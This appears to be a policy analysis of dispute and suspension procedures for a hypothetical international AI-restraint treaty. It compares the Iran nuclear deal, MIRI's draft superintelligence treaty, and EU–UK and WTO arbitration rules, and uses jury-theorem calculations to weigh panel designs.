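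On 2 December 2026 Iran wrote to the UN Secretary-General to reject his latest report on Resolution 2231. It maintained that the resolution had expired and that he had no mandate to report on it, according to *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times.

This shows a risk for the invented treaty if its findings take effect automatically. If the treaty restored a right without a vote but left the staff, budget or inspectors to a later decision, the losing side could block that decision instead.

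### Who accepted whose judgment?

| Who judged, and when | What it concluded | Who rejected this | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2018 | The deal was not worth keeping | Iran, the Europeans, Russia and China | American sanctions returned and largely worked |
| Iran, May 2019 | Relief had failed, so it could cut back | The United States and the Europeans | Iran exceeded its limits in steps |
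| Three European states, January 2020 | Iran was not performing | Iran | Talks without a deadline |
| United States, August 2020 | Iran was in significant non-performance | 13 Council members, and Iran | UN sanctions stayed off |
| Three European states, August 2025 | Iran was in significant non-performance | Iran, Russia and China | UN sanctions returned, but Russia and China do not recognise them |

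No accused state ever accepted a judgment against it. A judgment's effect depended mostly on what the judging state controlled. The United States controlled access to its banks and markets, and Iran controlled its centrifuges, so both could act immediately. The Europeans needed the UN to treat their notice as valid.

The inspectors were the only body whose findings both sides used, but they measured quantities and did not judge whether a failure was significant or who was to blame. The advisory board might have judged both, but nobody convened one. Its opinion would not have been binding, but an independent finding in 2018 that the United States had failed to perform would have made it harder for the Europeans to argue in 2020 that Iran had no grounds for reducing its own compliance.

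### Did Iran's suspension restore the relief?

Iran's threats produced offers and meetings, but no lasting return of the benefits. In September 2019 France proposed a credit line of about $15 billion to bring Iran back within the deal's limits, but this depended on American approval, which never came. The European trade company completed a single transaction and closed in 2023.

The best evidence in favour of suspension is that the United States joined indirect talks in Vienna in April 2021, and that by 2022 the two sides were close to an agreement. But during his 2020 campaign, when Iran was still enriching uranium to less than 5%, Biden had already promised to return to the deal. Iran's later steps may have made the talks more urgent, but they also made an agreement harder to reach because there was more to undo.

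The American method did no better. The United States ended sanctions relief to obtain stricter limits, but Iran abandoned the limits it had already accepted. The sanctions of 2025 have not brought the inspectors back either, although the bombing makes it impossible to tell what sanctions alone would have achieved.

### Was it proportionate?

Iran's early reductions in compliance were probably proportionate. Iran waited a year, announced each step in advance, left about 60 days between steps and kept the inspectors in place. It could have diluted or exported the extra uranium within weeks. A few hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.5% was a mild response to the loss of most of its oil exports. The early reductions would have met most of the conditions for countermeasures, although Iran owed the nuclear limits to Europe, Russia and China as well as to the United States.

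Enrichment to 60% is much harder to defend. It had little plausible civilian use in Iran, and it put the country close to a bomb, the danger the deal existed to prevent. Iran also cut the inspections that could have reassured the others. These steps were no longer only a response to the missing sanctions relief. Iran began enriching to 20% weeks after the killing of its leading nuclear scientist, and to 60% days after sabotage at Natanz, and it blamed Israel for both attacks. Paragraph 36 does not cover grievances of that kind, but once Iran had stopped performing, the clause set no limit on how far it could go and did not require it to justify each new step.

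International courts review the use of self-judging clauses for good faith. Such a review might have approved Iran's 2019 steps and rejected its 2021 steps, but the deal provided no reviewer who could judge them separately. The Europeans could only accept Iran's reductions in compliance or bring back every UN sanction at once, and for five years they did neither.

Some of Iran's reductions in compliance also had permanent effects. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in late 2015, and it could in principle do so again with whatever has survived the bombing. But it cannot give up what its engineers learned from building and running advanced centrifuges after 2019. A restrained state that trained a frontier model during a suspension would likewise be unable to give up what its researchers learned.

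## Who would decide under the AI agreements now proposed?

The Iran deal included a written procedure for complaints, though its participants disagreed over how to use it. As of early December 2026, governments had nothing similar for AI. Researchers have drafted treaties, and in the most detailed draft the United States and China would rule on complaints against themselves.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

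The September 2026 agreement between Washington and Beijing provided for talks on AI as well as the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which give the purpose of the talks as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

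The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called only for closer communication on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control.

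The other new commitments come from companies. On 3 December the White House met the six American firms that had signed its voluntary accord. They promised an outside auditor by the end of December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Other states are not parties to the accord, so a foreign government that doubted a company's compliance would have no right to complain under it.

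A binding restraint treaty looks distant. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to TechRadar, the rules address Chinese organisations that rent computing capacity abroad. A leading state thus cut others' computing access on its own judgment, as the five do in the invented treaty, but it had not promised anyone this access.

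Some middle powers want more. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that it was "past time" for international frameworks on AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency to agree on an AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a plan to unite rich countries around common standards. Few people know what form the pact would take, and Burnham would need American and Chinese approval. India, South Africa and the African Union belong to the G20, so some states that a treaty would restrain could join the talks.

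India has also moved closer to Washington. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November India joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. A government that gets its chips through such a partnership has more to lose by accusing the United States of breaking a treaty.

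### A council of two

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that argues for halting work towards superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval. States would have to move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities.

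These limits also bind the United States and China, so the agreement does not divide states into those that may train frontier models and those that may not. The two countries would still keep an advantage, because most frontier AI development happens there and developers could go on using models they trained before the agreement, although they could not retrain them extensively.

The United States and China would hold nearly all the power to decide. They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, although the council may admit others. The council's "proactive" decisions require consensus. A technical body runs inspections and adjusts the limits, but either council member can veto its decisions, and the council appoints and can recall its head. The council can invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

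MIRI's researchers defend this on practical grounds. No agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and they expect both to insist on using their own intelligence services to check compliance. A small council can also change the rules quickly. They leave further council seats to negotiation, because other powerful states will join only if the terms suit their interests.

MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a joint American and Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before another country overtook them. The two leaders therefore have much to gain from the restraint of third states. But the researchers expect to obtain it mainly through the two countries' influence, by offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure and imposing sanctions where these fail. An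 agreement built on that expectation has less need to give third states a remedy.

They write that the council "emulates" the governing board of the nuclear inspection system. The likeness is slight, because that board decides by majority.

### A third state complains about the United States

Suppose a restrained state has evidence that an American company secretly trained a model above the limit. The complaint would go through Article XI of the MIRI draft:

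1. The complaining state notifies the United States and informs the council and the head of the technical body.
2. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
3. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaining state may ask the council to help adjudicate. It may also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice.
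4. The council votes on the inspection. It needs consensus, so the United States can refuse.
5. The council may ask the technical body to collect documents and recommend a solution. Here too an American objection is enough, because each member can veto what the technical body does.
6. The council decides whether the United States broke the agreement. The United States votes on this.

The procedure moves quickly until the accused state answers, but it sets no deadline after that. If the United States denies the charge and votes no, it can leave the complaint unresolved indefinitely. Article III gives no voting rule other than consensus for a finding of breach, though one could argue that such a finding is not a "proactive" decision and so does not need consensus. The draft also does not bar a council member from voting on its own case.

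The inspection rule is the most surprising choice. It lets an accused member block any inspection on its own, although MIRI's researchers took these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes them hard to block. Under Article IX of that Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

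The complaining state would also be short of evidence. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, while the council gives other states only "appropriate" information. Their best source would probably be a whistleblower, since the draft forbids retaliation against people who report violations to any party and requires parties to offer them asylum.

China is in a much stronger position than a third state to catch the United States. A declared American training run between the two thresholds could not start until on-site inspectors from both countries had approved it in writing, so China could stop the run without proving a breach. To detect a secret run, China would have its own intelligence and all of the technical body's data. But like a third state, it could not obtain a formal finding, because the United States could still block one with its vote.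 The same holds with the roles reversed, so the two leaders can watch and obstruct each other, while a third state needs one of them as a sponsor.

If the complaint were against another restrained state, neither council member would be judging itself, and the accused state would have no vote. If Washington and Beijing agreed, they could demand closer monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Either could protect a close ally by withholding its agreement.

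Under the MIRI draft, the invented treaty's central complaint, that half of the promised computing time never arrived, would probably fail before anyone voted. The draft lists access to infrastructure as a possible incentive to join, but it sets no amount or date. A state may raise any concern about how others implement the agreement, but without a stated quota the council has nothing to measure deliveries against.

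### What the complaining state could do next

Article XI lists only measures for the council to take against the violator. It does not release a complaining state from any of its own duties, so a state that wanted to suspend them would have to rely on general treaty law. If the United States really had trained a model above the limit, the rule on breaches that radically change every party's position would probably allow a state to suspend its duties after giving notice.

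Using that right could be dangerous. Under Article II, anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Article XII lets any party respond to credible evidence of such activities with "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. Except in emergencies, these are supposed to be a last resort after steps such as sanctions. They can target states outside the agreement as well as parties, so a suspending state could not escape them by arguing that the limits no longer applied to it. Refusing inspections is a milder step, but it also carries some risk because the other parties may take it as a sign of hidden chips.

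MIRI's researchers hold that superintelligence threatens everyone no matter who builds it. On that premise, a second forbidden training run would not remedy the first, and the proper response to an American breach would be to stop the Americans. They concede, however, that leaders might come to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against that of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

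A restrained state formally has the same right to take Protective Actions as the United States, but few states could disable an American data centre, and none could count on doing so safely.

The council also reviews each use of force. Suppose the United States sabotages a data centre in a restrained state, claiming to have evidence of a forbidden project there. It must publish a statement naming its target, its purpose and the conditions for stopping. The attacked state can complain of misuse to the council, but the United States can block a finding that the attack was unnecessary or disproportionate. The other parties have promised not to retaliate against "measured" actions, and only the council can authoritatively decide that an action was not measured, so a deadlock protects the state that has already acted.

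MIRI's researchers included these provisions openly because they think states would use force anyway, and that clear rules deter cheating and make abuse harder. They set short deadlines for the accused state's reply so that other states might wait for a ruling before acting. The weakness is that the council does not have to rule.

### Fifteen seats instead of two

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version of the treaty. It appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Much of the treaty's text matches the later draft, including the steps and deadlines for complaints. The earlier version has a different council, and the largest differences between the two concern who votes.

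| | Online draft | Later MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected for two years | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Finding a breach | Majority | Consensus, on the natural reading |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Approving a medium-sized training run | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, but it can extend the period | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
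| Evidence of a declared run that broke the rules | The agency gives every party enough to judge for itself | The technical body sends everything to the United States and China |
| Who pays | All parties | Council members |

Under the online draft's rules, a complaint against the United States could succeed. If all 15 members voted, eight votes would be enough, so the five permanent members could lose even if they voted together. They could not block a meeting by staying away, because the ten elected members would meet the quorum of ten. The accused state could still vote, but it would have only one of the 15 votes.

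It is uncertain whether eight governments would vote against the United States. The ten elected seats follow a geographical formula, so some would go to American allies and others to states that depend on American or Chinese chips. The nuclear board's votes on Iran show that a majority rule can produce findings against a state with powerful friends, but Iran supplied none of the voters with anything essential.

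The online draft also has a conference in which each party has one vote, so the 40 restrained states of the invented treaty would outnumber the five leading states. But the conference considers the compliance matters that the council reports to it, so a complaint the council never reports may not reach the conference.

A finding would still not entitle the complaining state to suspend. Both drafts have the same list of penalties, and the online draft has no clause on suspension. Its withdrawal clause requires a state that invokes its supreme interests to give 12 months' notice and spend that year helping the agency make sure that the state cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. The state must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the agency approves, or make them permanently unusable. Protective Actions remain possible after the state has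 left.

A restrained state with a real grievance would have to give up its chips if it left, even though another party had broken the agreement. The clause also applies to the United States, but a government with thousands of times as many chips is unlikely to hand them over after deciding to leave, and the other parties would have little beyond sanctions and force to make it do so.

The two versions also have different amendment rules. In the online draft, an amendment needed every party's acceptance, although one recommended by the council would pass if no party rejected it within 90 days. Any restrained state could therefore stop the leaders from rewriting their promises. The later version deliberately requires fewer parties to agree to a change, which makes it easier to keep up with the technology. But it also removes that veto, a protection Antigua lacked when the United States set about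 revising its trade commitments after losing the gambling case.

### Fixed terms, experts and safety institutes

Other proposals focus less on complaints and more on deciding when restraint should end. Finke imagines an agreement to limit training that the NATO countries and China would sign first and press others to join. The paper recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

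That organisation would judge the safety of AI, but the scheme gives nobody the task of judging whether a party kept its promises. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot physically stop one another's AI projects, so a party that broke the agreement would mainly suffer a damaged reputation. Others might impose sanctions or go to the Security Council, where the leading states have vetoes.

A fixed term could still help a restrained state, because it changes what happens when the parties disagree. Finke discusses a simple version in which the signatories vote at the end of the period on whether to extend the limit. A state that never received its computing time could vote against the extension for any reason, without anyone having to find a breach. Its leverage would depend on the voting rule and on how long it had to wait. If the extension failed, the restraint would end for everyone, including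 states that had kept their promises. Finke adds that AI companies would use the last months to prepare for a fast restart.

Notice periods affect the restrained states too. Finke proposes four months, while the online draft requires 12. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to compete with the signatories and begins to build a data centre. The fastest such project has taken about four months, so the leading signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke bases the period on this emergency for leading states, not on the position of a state that has stopped receiving what it was promised. Four months is short by the standards of other treaties, since only 28% of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites had a notice period of four months or less.

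Signatories could also appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax the limit only with its approval. Finke expects governments to resist this, because they may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. Asking the council a narrower question, such as whether scientists have solved a listed set of technical problems, would leave less room for disagreement. By the same reasoning, experts could probably rule more easily on how much computing time a leading state had provided than on whether it had a good security reason to withhold any.

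The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* gives technical bodies more power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. The network could therefore act against a company in a leading state, but only because its model was dangerous. A state that never received its promised benefits would need another forum. The enforcement ladder in *The Open-Weight Paradox* also doesn't cover undelivered benefits.

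Finke mentions, but does not rely on, an idea that would make a finding less important. Each signatory would hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt a rival's AI development by withholding its key. Restrained states with such keys could respond to a missed delivery by switching off the supplier's chips, without loosening their own restraint or needing a vote. A leading state is unlikely to give 40 governments that power over its economy, especially when any of them could use it on a pretext. The technology is not ready either. MIRI's researchers consider remote chip controls to be at an early stage and expect that owners could get around them.

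## Which design guards against both blocked and abusive suspensions?

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how each design would handle complaints under the invented treaty. Suppose that on 100 occasions a restrained state could claim that the leading states had failed to deliver. The leading states really did fail on 40 of them. On the other 60, they delivered in full or had a reason for withholding that the treaty accepts. The restrained states claim a right to suspend on all 40 real failures and, as a pretext, on 20 of the other 60 occasions. An ideal design would allow the 40 justified claims and reject the 20 pretexts.

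### When governments decide

If each restrained state judges for itself, all 60 claims succeed. The result is 40 justified suspensions and 20 unjustified ones.

If a suspension needs a double majority, as a decision under the Montreal Protocol does, leading states that vote as a bloc against every claim will block the real complaints along with the pretexts. Leading states don't always vote together, and the Europeans sided against the United States over Iran. But in the invented treaty all five withheld the quota, so all five would be voting on their own conduct. Even if each voted honestly on one real complaint in five, independently of the others, at least three would vote honestly on the same complaint only about 6% of the time, so about two of the 40 would succeed.

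The drafters could reverse the vote, so that a suspension stands unless a double majority overturns it. This would move the veto from the five to the 40 restrained states, which could block every attempt to overturn by voting as a bloc. The result is again 40 justified and 20 unjustified suspensions. When governments vote according to their interests, their votes don't show whether the computing time arrived, so no way of counting them can separate real complaints from pretexts.

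### When five panellists decide

Suppose instead that a panel of five people decides by majority whether the leading states failed to perform. Each panellist is right 80% of the time, whether the complaint is real or a pretext, and their mistakes are independent. The panel is right whenever at least three of its members are:

- exactly three are right in 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5% of cases
- exactly four are right in 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0% of cases
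- all five are right in 0.8⁵ = 32.8% of cases

The panel therefore decides correctly 94.2% of the time. It allows about 37.7 of the 40 real complaints and wrongly allows 5.8% of the 20 pretexts, or about 1.2. If each panellist is right only 60% of the time, the panel is right 68.3% of the time, and it allows about 27.3 real complaints and 6.3 pretexts.

| Who decides | Justified suspensions allowed (of 40) | Justified suspensions blocked | Unjustified suspensions allowed (of 20) |
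|---|---|---|---|
| Each restrained state | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Double majority needed to approve | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Double majority needed to overturn | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Five neutral panellists, each right 80% of the time | 37.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Five neutral panellists, each right 60% of the time | 27.3 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| As in the 80% panel, but two always side with the leading states | 20.5 | 19.5 | 0.2 |

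A panel of competent outsiders is the only design in the table that keeps both errors low. The table treats the number of failures and pretexts as fixed, but both would probably change with the design. Leading states have less reason to deliver if they can veto every response, so the rule that requires approval would probably lead to more than 40 failures. Restrained states would try fewer pretexts if they expected a competent panel.

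### When the panellists make the same mistake

These sums use a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). If each voter is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If nine panellists were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 98% of the time.

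According to the entry, voters are probably seldom independent, even when they never speak to one another. They usually see the same evidence and have learned the same methods, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. In the invented treaty, all five panellists would read the same usage logs from the leading states' data centres. Suppose the logs mislead all of them in one case out of ten, and each panellist is right in eight of the other nine on average. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but the panel is now right only 89% of the time and allows 35.6 justified and 2.2 unjustified suspensions. Adding panellists hardly helps, because even a very large panel would still be wrong when the logs mislead everyone. If all five always made the same mistakes, the panel would be no better than one person and would allow 32 justified and 4 unjustified suspensions.

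The panel keeps its advantage even when its members share a fair amount of error, but drafters should fund a second source of evidence before paying for more panellists. Two technical teams could measure deliveries separately, for instance one from the supplier's logs and the other from users' records.

A panel's staff can also lead its members into the same error. Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc analysed the writing style of WTO rulings and argued that the organisation's staff, who "hold the pen", have taken control from the panellists. A reply, *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, objects that style shows who wrote a ruling, not who decided it. That is a fair objection to the claim about control, but if five panellists all start from the same staff draft, a mistake in it can reach all of them, however freely each one decides. Panellists could reduce this risk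 by writing down a provisional view before they read the draft.

### Who chooses the panellists

The panel's accuracy depends on who is appointed to it. If two of the five panellists always side with the leading states, a complaint succeeds only when the other three all accept it. That happens with 0.8³ = 51.2% of the real complaints and 0.2³ = 0.8% of the pretexts, so the panel allows 20.5 real complaints and 0.2 pretexts. Two panellists who always sided with the restrained states would raise those figures to 39.7 and 9.8. Partisans on opposite sides do less harm because their votes offset each other. With one on each side, the remaining three decide by majority and allow 35.8 real complaints and 2.1 pretexts. With two on each side, the fifth panellist decides alone and allows 32 and 4.

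Research on the International Court of Justice suggests that this kind of bias is a real risk. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favor the states that appoint them and states about as rich as their own, but little or no sign that they follow regional or military alliances. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, also found that judges favored their home or appointing states in cases decided from 2005 to 2016. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, compared judges' votes in divided cases with their home states' votes in the UN General Assembly. Both sets of votes split mainly between pro-Western and anti-Western states, and judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to favor anti-Western litigants.

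The 40 should worry most about the bias towards states of similar wealth, because the leading states are likely to be richer than most of them. Barring panellists from judging their own country would not remove this bias. But these studies are of judges deciding broad legal questions, where sympathy can affect the ruling. Sympathy would have less influence on a panel that counts computing hours, though it would have more if the panel also had to decide whether a security reason was good enough.

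The drafters could ask both groups of states to approve a standing list of panellists before any dispute arises, when nobody knows whose case each person will hear. Five panellists, chosen by lot from the list, would hear each case. If either group refused to approve new names, the existing panellists would stay in office, and a named official would fill any seats still empty. Without that fallback, a double majority for appointments would let the leading states disable the panel by blocking new members, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body.

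### How much worse is one error than the other?

The best design depends on how much harm each error does, which the table doesn't show. Suppose an unjustified suspension does *w* times as much harm as a blocked one. The total harm is then 2.3 + 1.2*w* with the 80% panel, 20*w* with self-judging, and 40 with a rule that blocks every suspension. The panel does the least harm when *w* is between about one-eighth and 32. With the 60% panel, that range shrinks to between 0.9 and 4.3, so a weak panel is worth having only if the two errors are about equally harmful or an unjustified suspension is a few times worse.

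The harm from an unjustified suspension depends on what the state stops doing. If it withholds a report, it can send the report later, so *w* may be below one. If it trains a forbidden model, others can't verify that every copy has been deleted, so *w* could be far above 32. In that case, blocking every such suspension would do less harm than relying on even a good panel. A single rule for all suspensions would have to treat these two cases alike.

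The drafters of the invented treaty can guard against both blocked and abusive suspensions by letting a restrained state take small, reversible steps on its own judgment and requiring a finding that the advantaged party has failed to perform before the state takes larger ones. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe a similar arrangement in trade law for cases in which checking the facts is possible but costly. Governments may set tariffs freely up to an agreed cap and may exceed it only after someone verifies the facts that justify doing so.

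More serious steps can also require more votes. If four of the five panellists must agree, the 80% panel allows 29.5 justified and 0.1 unjustified suspensions. Requiring four votes is better than three when an unjustified suspension is more than eight times as harmful as blocking a justified one. Below that ratio, three votes are enough.

### Who bears the delay

A correct decision may come too late to help. If complaints reach a yearly meeting at random times, a state waits six months on average. Unless the complaining state may stop performing its own obligations in the meantime, the leading states lose nothing by the delay and have a reason to prolong it. By comparison, the fastest-built frontier data centre took roughly four months.

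The trade agreement that Britain and the European Union concluded in 2020 handles delay differently. Each side worried that the other would weaken its labour or environmental rules, or pay larger subsidies, to help its own companies. Article 411, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lets either side take "rebalancing measures" if large differences in these policies have a material effect on trade or investment. It need not prove that the other side broke the agreement. The procedure has four steps:

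1. The side that wants to act gives notice of its planned measures, and the two sides have 14 days to talk.
2. If they don't agree, the other side has five days to ask for an arbitration tribunal. If it does not ask, the measures may begin, although it can still go to arbitration afterwards.
3. The tribunal has 30 days from its establishment to rule on whether the measures meet the agreement's conditions.
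4. If it misses the deadline, the measures may begin three days later, and the other side may respond with proportionate countermeasures until the ruling comes.

At first, the complaining side alone bears the burden of delay, until a date it can calculate in advance. If the ruling is late, both sides share the burden, so both have a reason to want the ruling. The other side must withdraw its countermeasures within five days of the ruling.

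A tribunal may find it hard to rule so quickly. In October 2024 the European Union requested arbitration over British limits on sandeel fishing, under the same agreement's ordinary procedure. The tribunal ruled on 28 April 2025 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2025), 185 days after the request. A panel that counted computing hours would have a narrower task, but if it also took 185 days, a restrained state would wait at least as long as it would on average for a yearly meeting.

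The rule for late rulings also affects how many errors of each kind occur. Suppose the 80% panel misses its deadline in one case out of six. If the suspension may then go ahead, the treaty allows 38.1 justified and 4.3 unjustified suspensions. If the claim fails instead, the figures are 31.4 and 1.0. Allowing suspension by default therefore adds nearly seven justified suspensions and more than three pretextual ones. That tradeoff is worth making for steps that the state can reverse, but not for training a large model.

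### When the leading states keep the records

The calculation assumed that panellists are equally good at recognising real failures and pretexts. That assumption fails if the leading states, which hold the delivery logs, withhold them. Suppose missing logs cut each panellist's chance of recognising a real failure to 40%. The majority would then allow only 12.7 of the 40 real complaints, while a single panellist would allow 16. Majority voting improves on a single judge when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, but does worse when each is more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that, for courts, stronger versions of the theorem require judges to be right more often than not about the guilty and about the innocent separately.

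More panellists cannot solve this problem, but making the supplier prove delivery can, because missing logs then count against the leading state.

Security evidence is harder to deal with. The EU–UK agreement lets an arbitration tribunal demand confidential commercial information, which the tribunal must then protect. But the agreement also repeats the GATT's security exception, which lets each side judge for itself what information to withhold. A treaty with both clauses would let a leading state withhold its delivery records by calling them a security matter. The invented treaty should therefore exclude those records from any security exception, even if intelligence about a suspected training run stays secret.

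### What a suspension should cost

Even if a panel judges accurately, a state with a weak claim has little to lose by trying. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) examines a similar problem with escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend a promise without leaving the treaty. In its model, two identical countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low, but each faces unpredictable pressure at home to protect its industries. A government under heavy pressure may break the rules for one period if it accepts an agreed penalty, and then return to cooperation.

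If the penalty for using the escape clause is too low, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too high, no government uses the clause, and the first severe shock makes one of them break the agreement. The best penalty is somewhere in between. Rosendorff and Milner expect governments to accept it voluntarily to protect their reputations, so the institution's main job is to make it public that a government has done so, not to enforce the penalty.

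Trade history fits the model. A government that used the GATT's escape clause had to compensate the exporting countries or face retaliation. Governments used that clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but took anti-dumping action, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970. Negotiators later made the escape clause less burdensome by barring retaliation for the first three years of each import restriction.

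Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties have rarely included such clauses, and suggest that governments face fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade. AI restraint is probably more like trade in this respect, because companies in many countries would keep pressing their governments to let them build.

Their theory doesn't fit the invented treaty exactly. A government that uses a trade escape clause is breaking its own promise to a partner that has done nothing wrong, so it makes sense for it to pay. But a restrained state that suspends because its computing time never arrived is the injured party, and charging it would reward the leading states for failing to deliver. The drafters could instead charge only for claims the panel rejects.

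Suppose a successful suspension is worth 100 units to the state that claims it, and a rejected claim brings only the penalty. A pretext gets past the 80% panel 5.8% of the time, so a penalty of just over 6 units makes pretexts unprofitable on average. An honest state wins 94.2% of the time, so it still gains on average unless the penalty exceeds about 1,600 units. With the 60% panel, the penalty must be above about 47 units to deter pretexts and below about 215 to keep honest states willing to complain. A less accurate panel therefore makes it easier to set the wrong penalty. If nobody reviews claims, any charge for suspending falls equally on honest and dishonest states.

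A cash penalty would mean little to a leading state and a lot to a poor one. Rosendorff and Milner model two identical countries and leave unequal ones for later work, though they expect a country that absorbs shocks more easily to prefer a higher cost. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study a waiting period instead of a payment. A country that has used the trade escape clause must wait as long as its last use lasted before using it again. They find that such a rule can make the parties better off on average. In the invented treaty, a state whose suspension proved unfounded would have to wait in the same way before suspending again. The same rule would apply to a leading state that had withheld computing time for a reason the panel rejected.

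### A combined procedure

The strongest design available uses self-judgment for small steps, a panel for larger ones, and a vote only as a last check. It would sort the steps into four levels:

- **Mild steps, on the state's own judgment:** It may stop paying its contribution to the treaty's budget, and may send its reports under seal to the treaty's secretariat instead of to the leading states.
- **Moderate steps, if three of five panellists agree:** It may turn away the leading states' inspectors while neutral ones continue their work, and may draw on a reserve of computing time that the leading states set aside in advance.
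- **Serious steps, if four of five panellists agree:** It may train models up to a second, higher limit, which a technical body has judged safe in advance, with neutral inspectors present.
- **Never, in response to a missing quota:** It may not train a model above the second limit.

The reserve serves the same purpose as compensation in trade disputes. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, explains that in ordinary disputes under the EU–UK agreement, the losing side first gets time to comply. If it still doesn't comply, the winner can ask for temporary compensation, and may suspend its own obligations if the two sides can't agree on it. Money would be a poor substitute for computing time, because a restrained state may find nobody willing to sell it computing time. The reserve should consist of time on machines outside the leading states' control.

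The timetable takes most of its periods from the EU–UK agreement. The parties would have agreed on quarterly deliveries, so a state could give notice as soon as one quarter's hours were missing.

| When | What happens | If somebody stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The restrained state gives notice, with its records and the steps it plans | Nobody can refuse the notice |
| Day 14 | Talks end, and mild steps may begin | Talks end even if one side never attended |
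| Day 19 | Last day for the leading states to request a panel | Without a request, moderate steps may begin |
| Day 29 | Five panellists chosen by lot take their seats | A named official fills empty seats |
| Day 59 | The panel rules on the shortfall | From day 62, moderate steps may begin, but not serious ones |
| Day 73 | Last day for majorities in both groups to overturn the ruling | The ruling stands |
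| When the missing hours arrive | The state resumes its duties within 30 days | The panel checks deliveries and can declare the suspension over |
| Six months after the steps began | The suspension expires unless the state renews it with new delivery records | It expires |
| Twelve months after the steps began | The parties review whether the bargain still works | The state may keep renewing while the shortfall lasts |

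The review after twelve months also comes from Article 411, which allows a review when a measure with a material impact has lasted that long. If the EU and Britain then can't agree on an amendment within a year of starting negotiations, either may end the whole trade part of their agreement on three months' notice. An AI treaty should not copy this termination right, because one failed negotiation over computing time could then release every party from its restraint.

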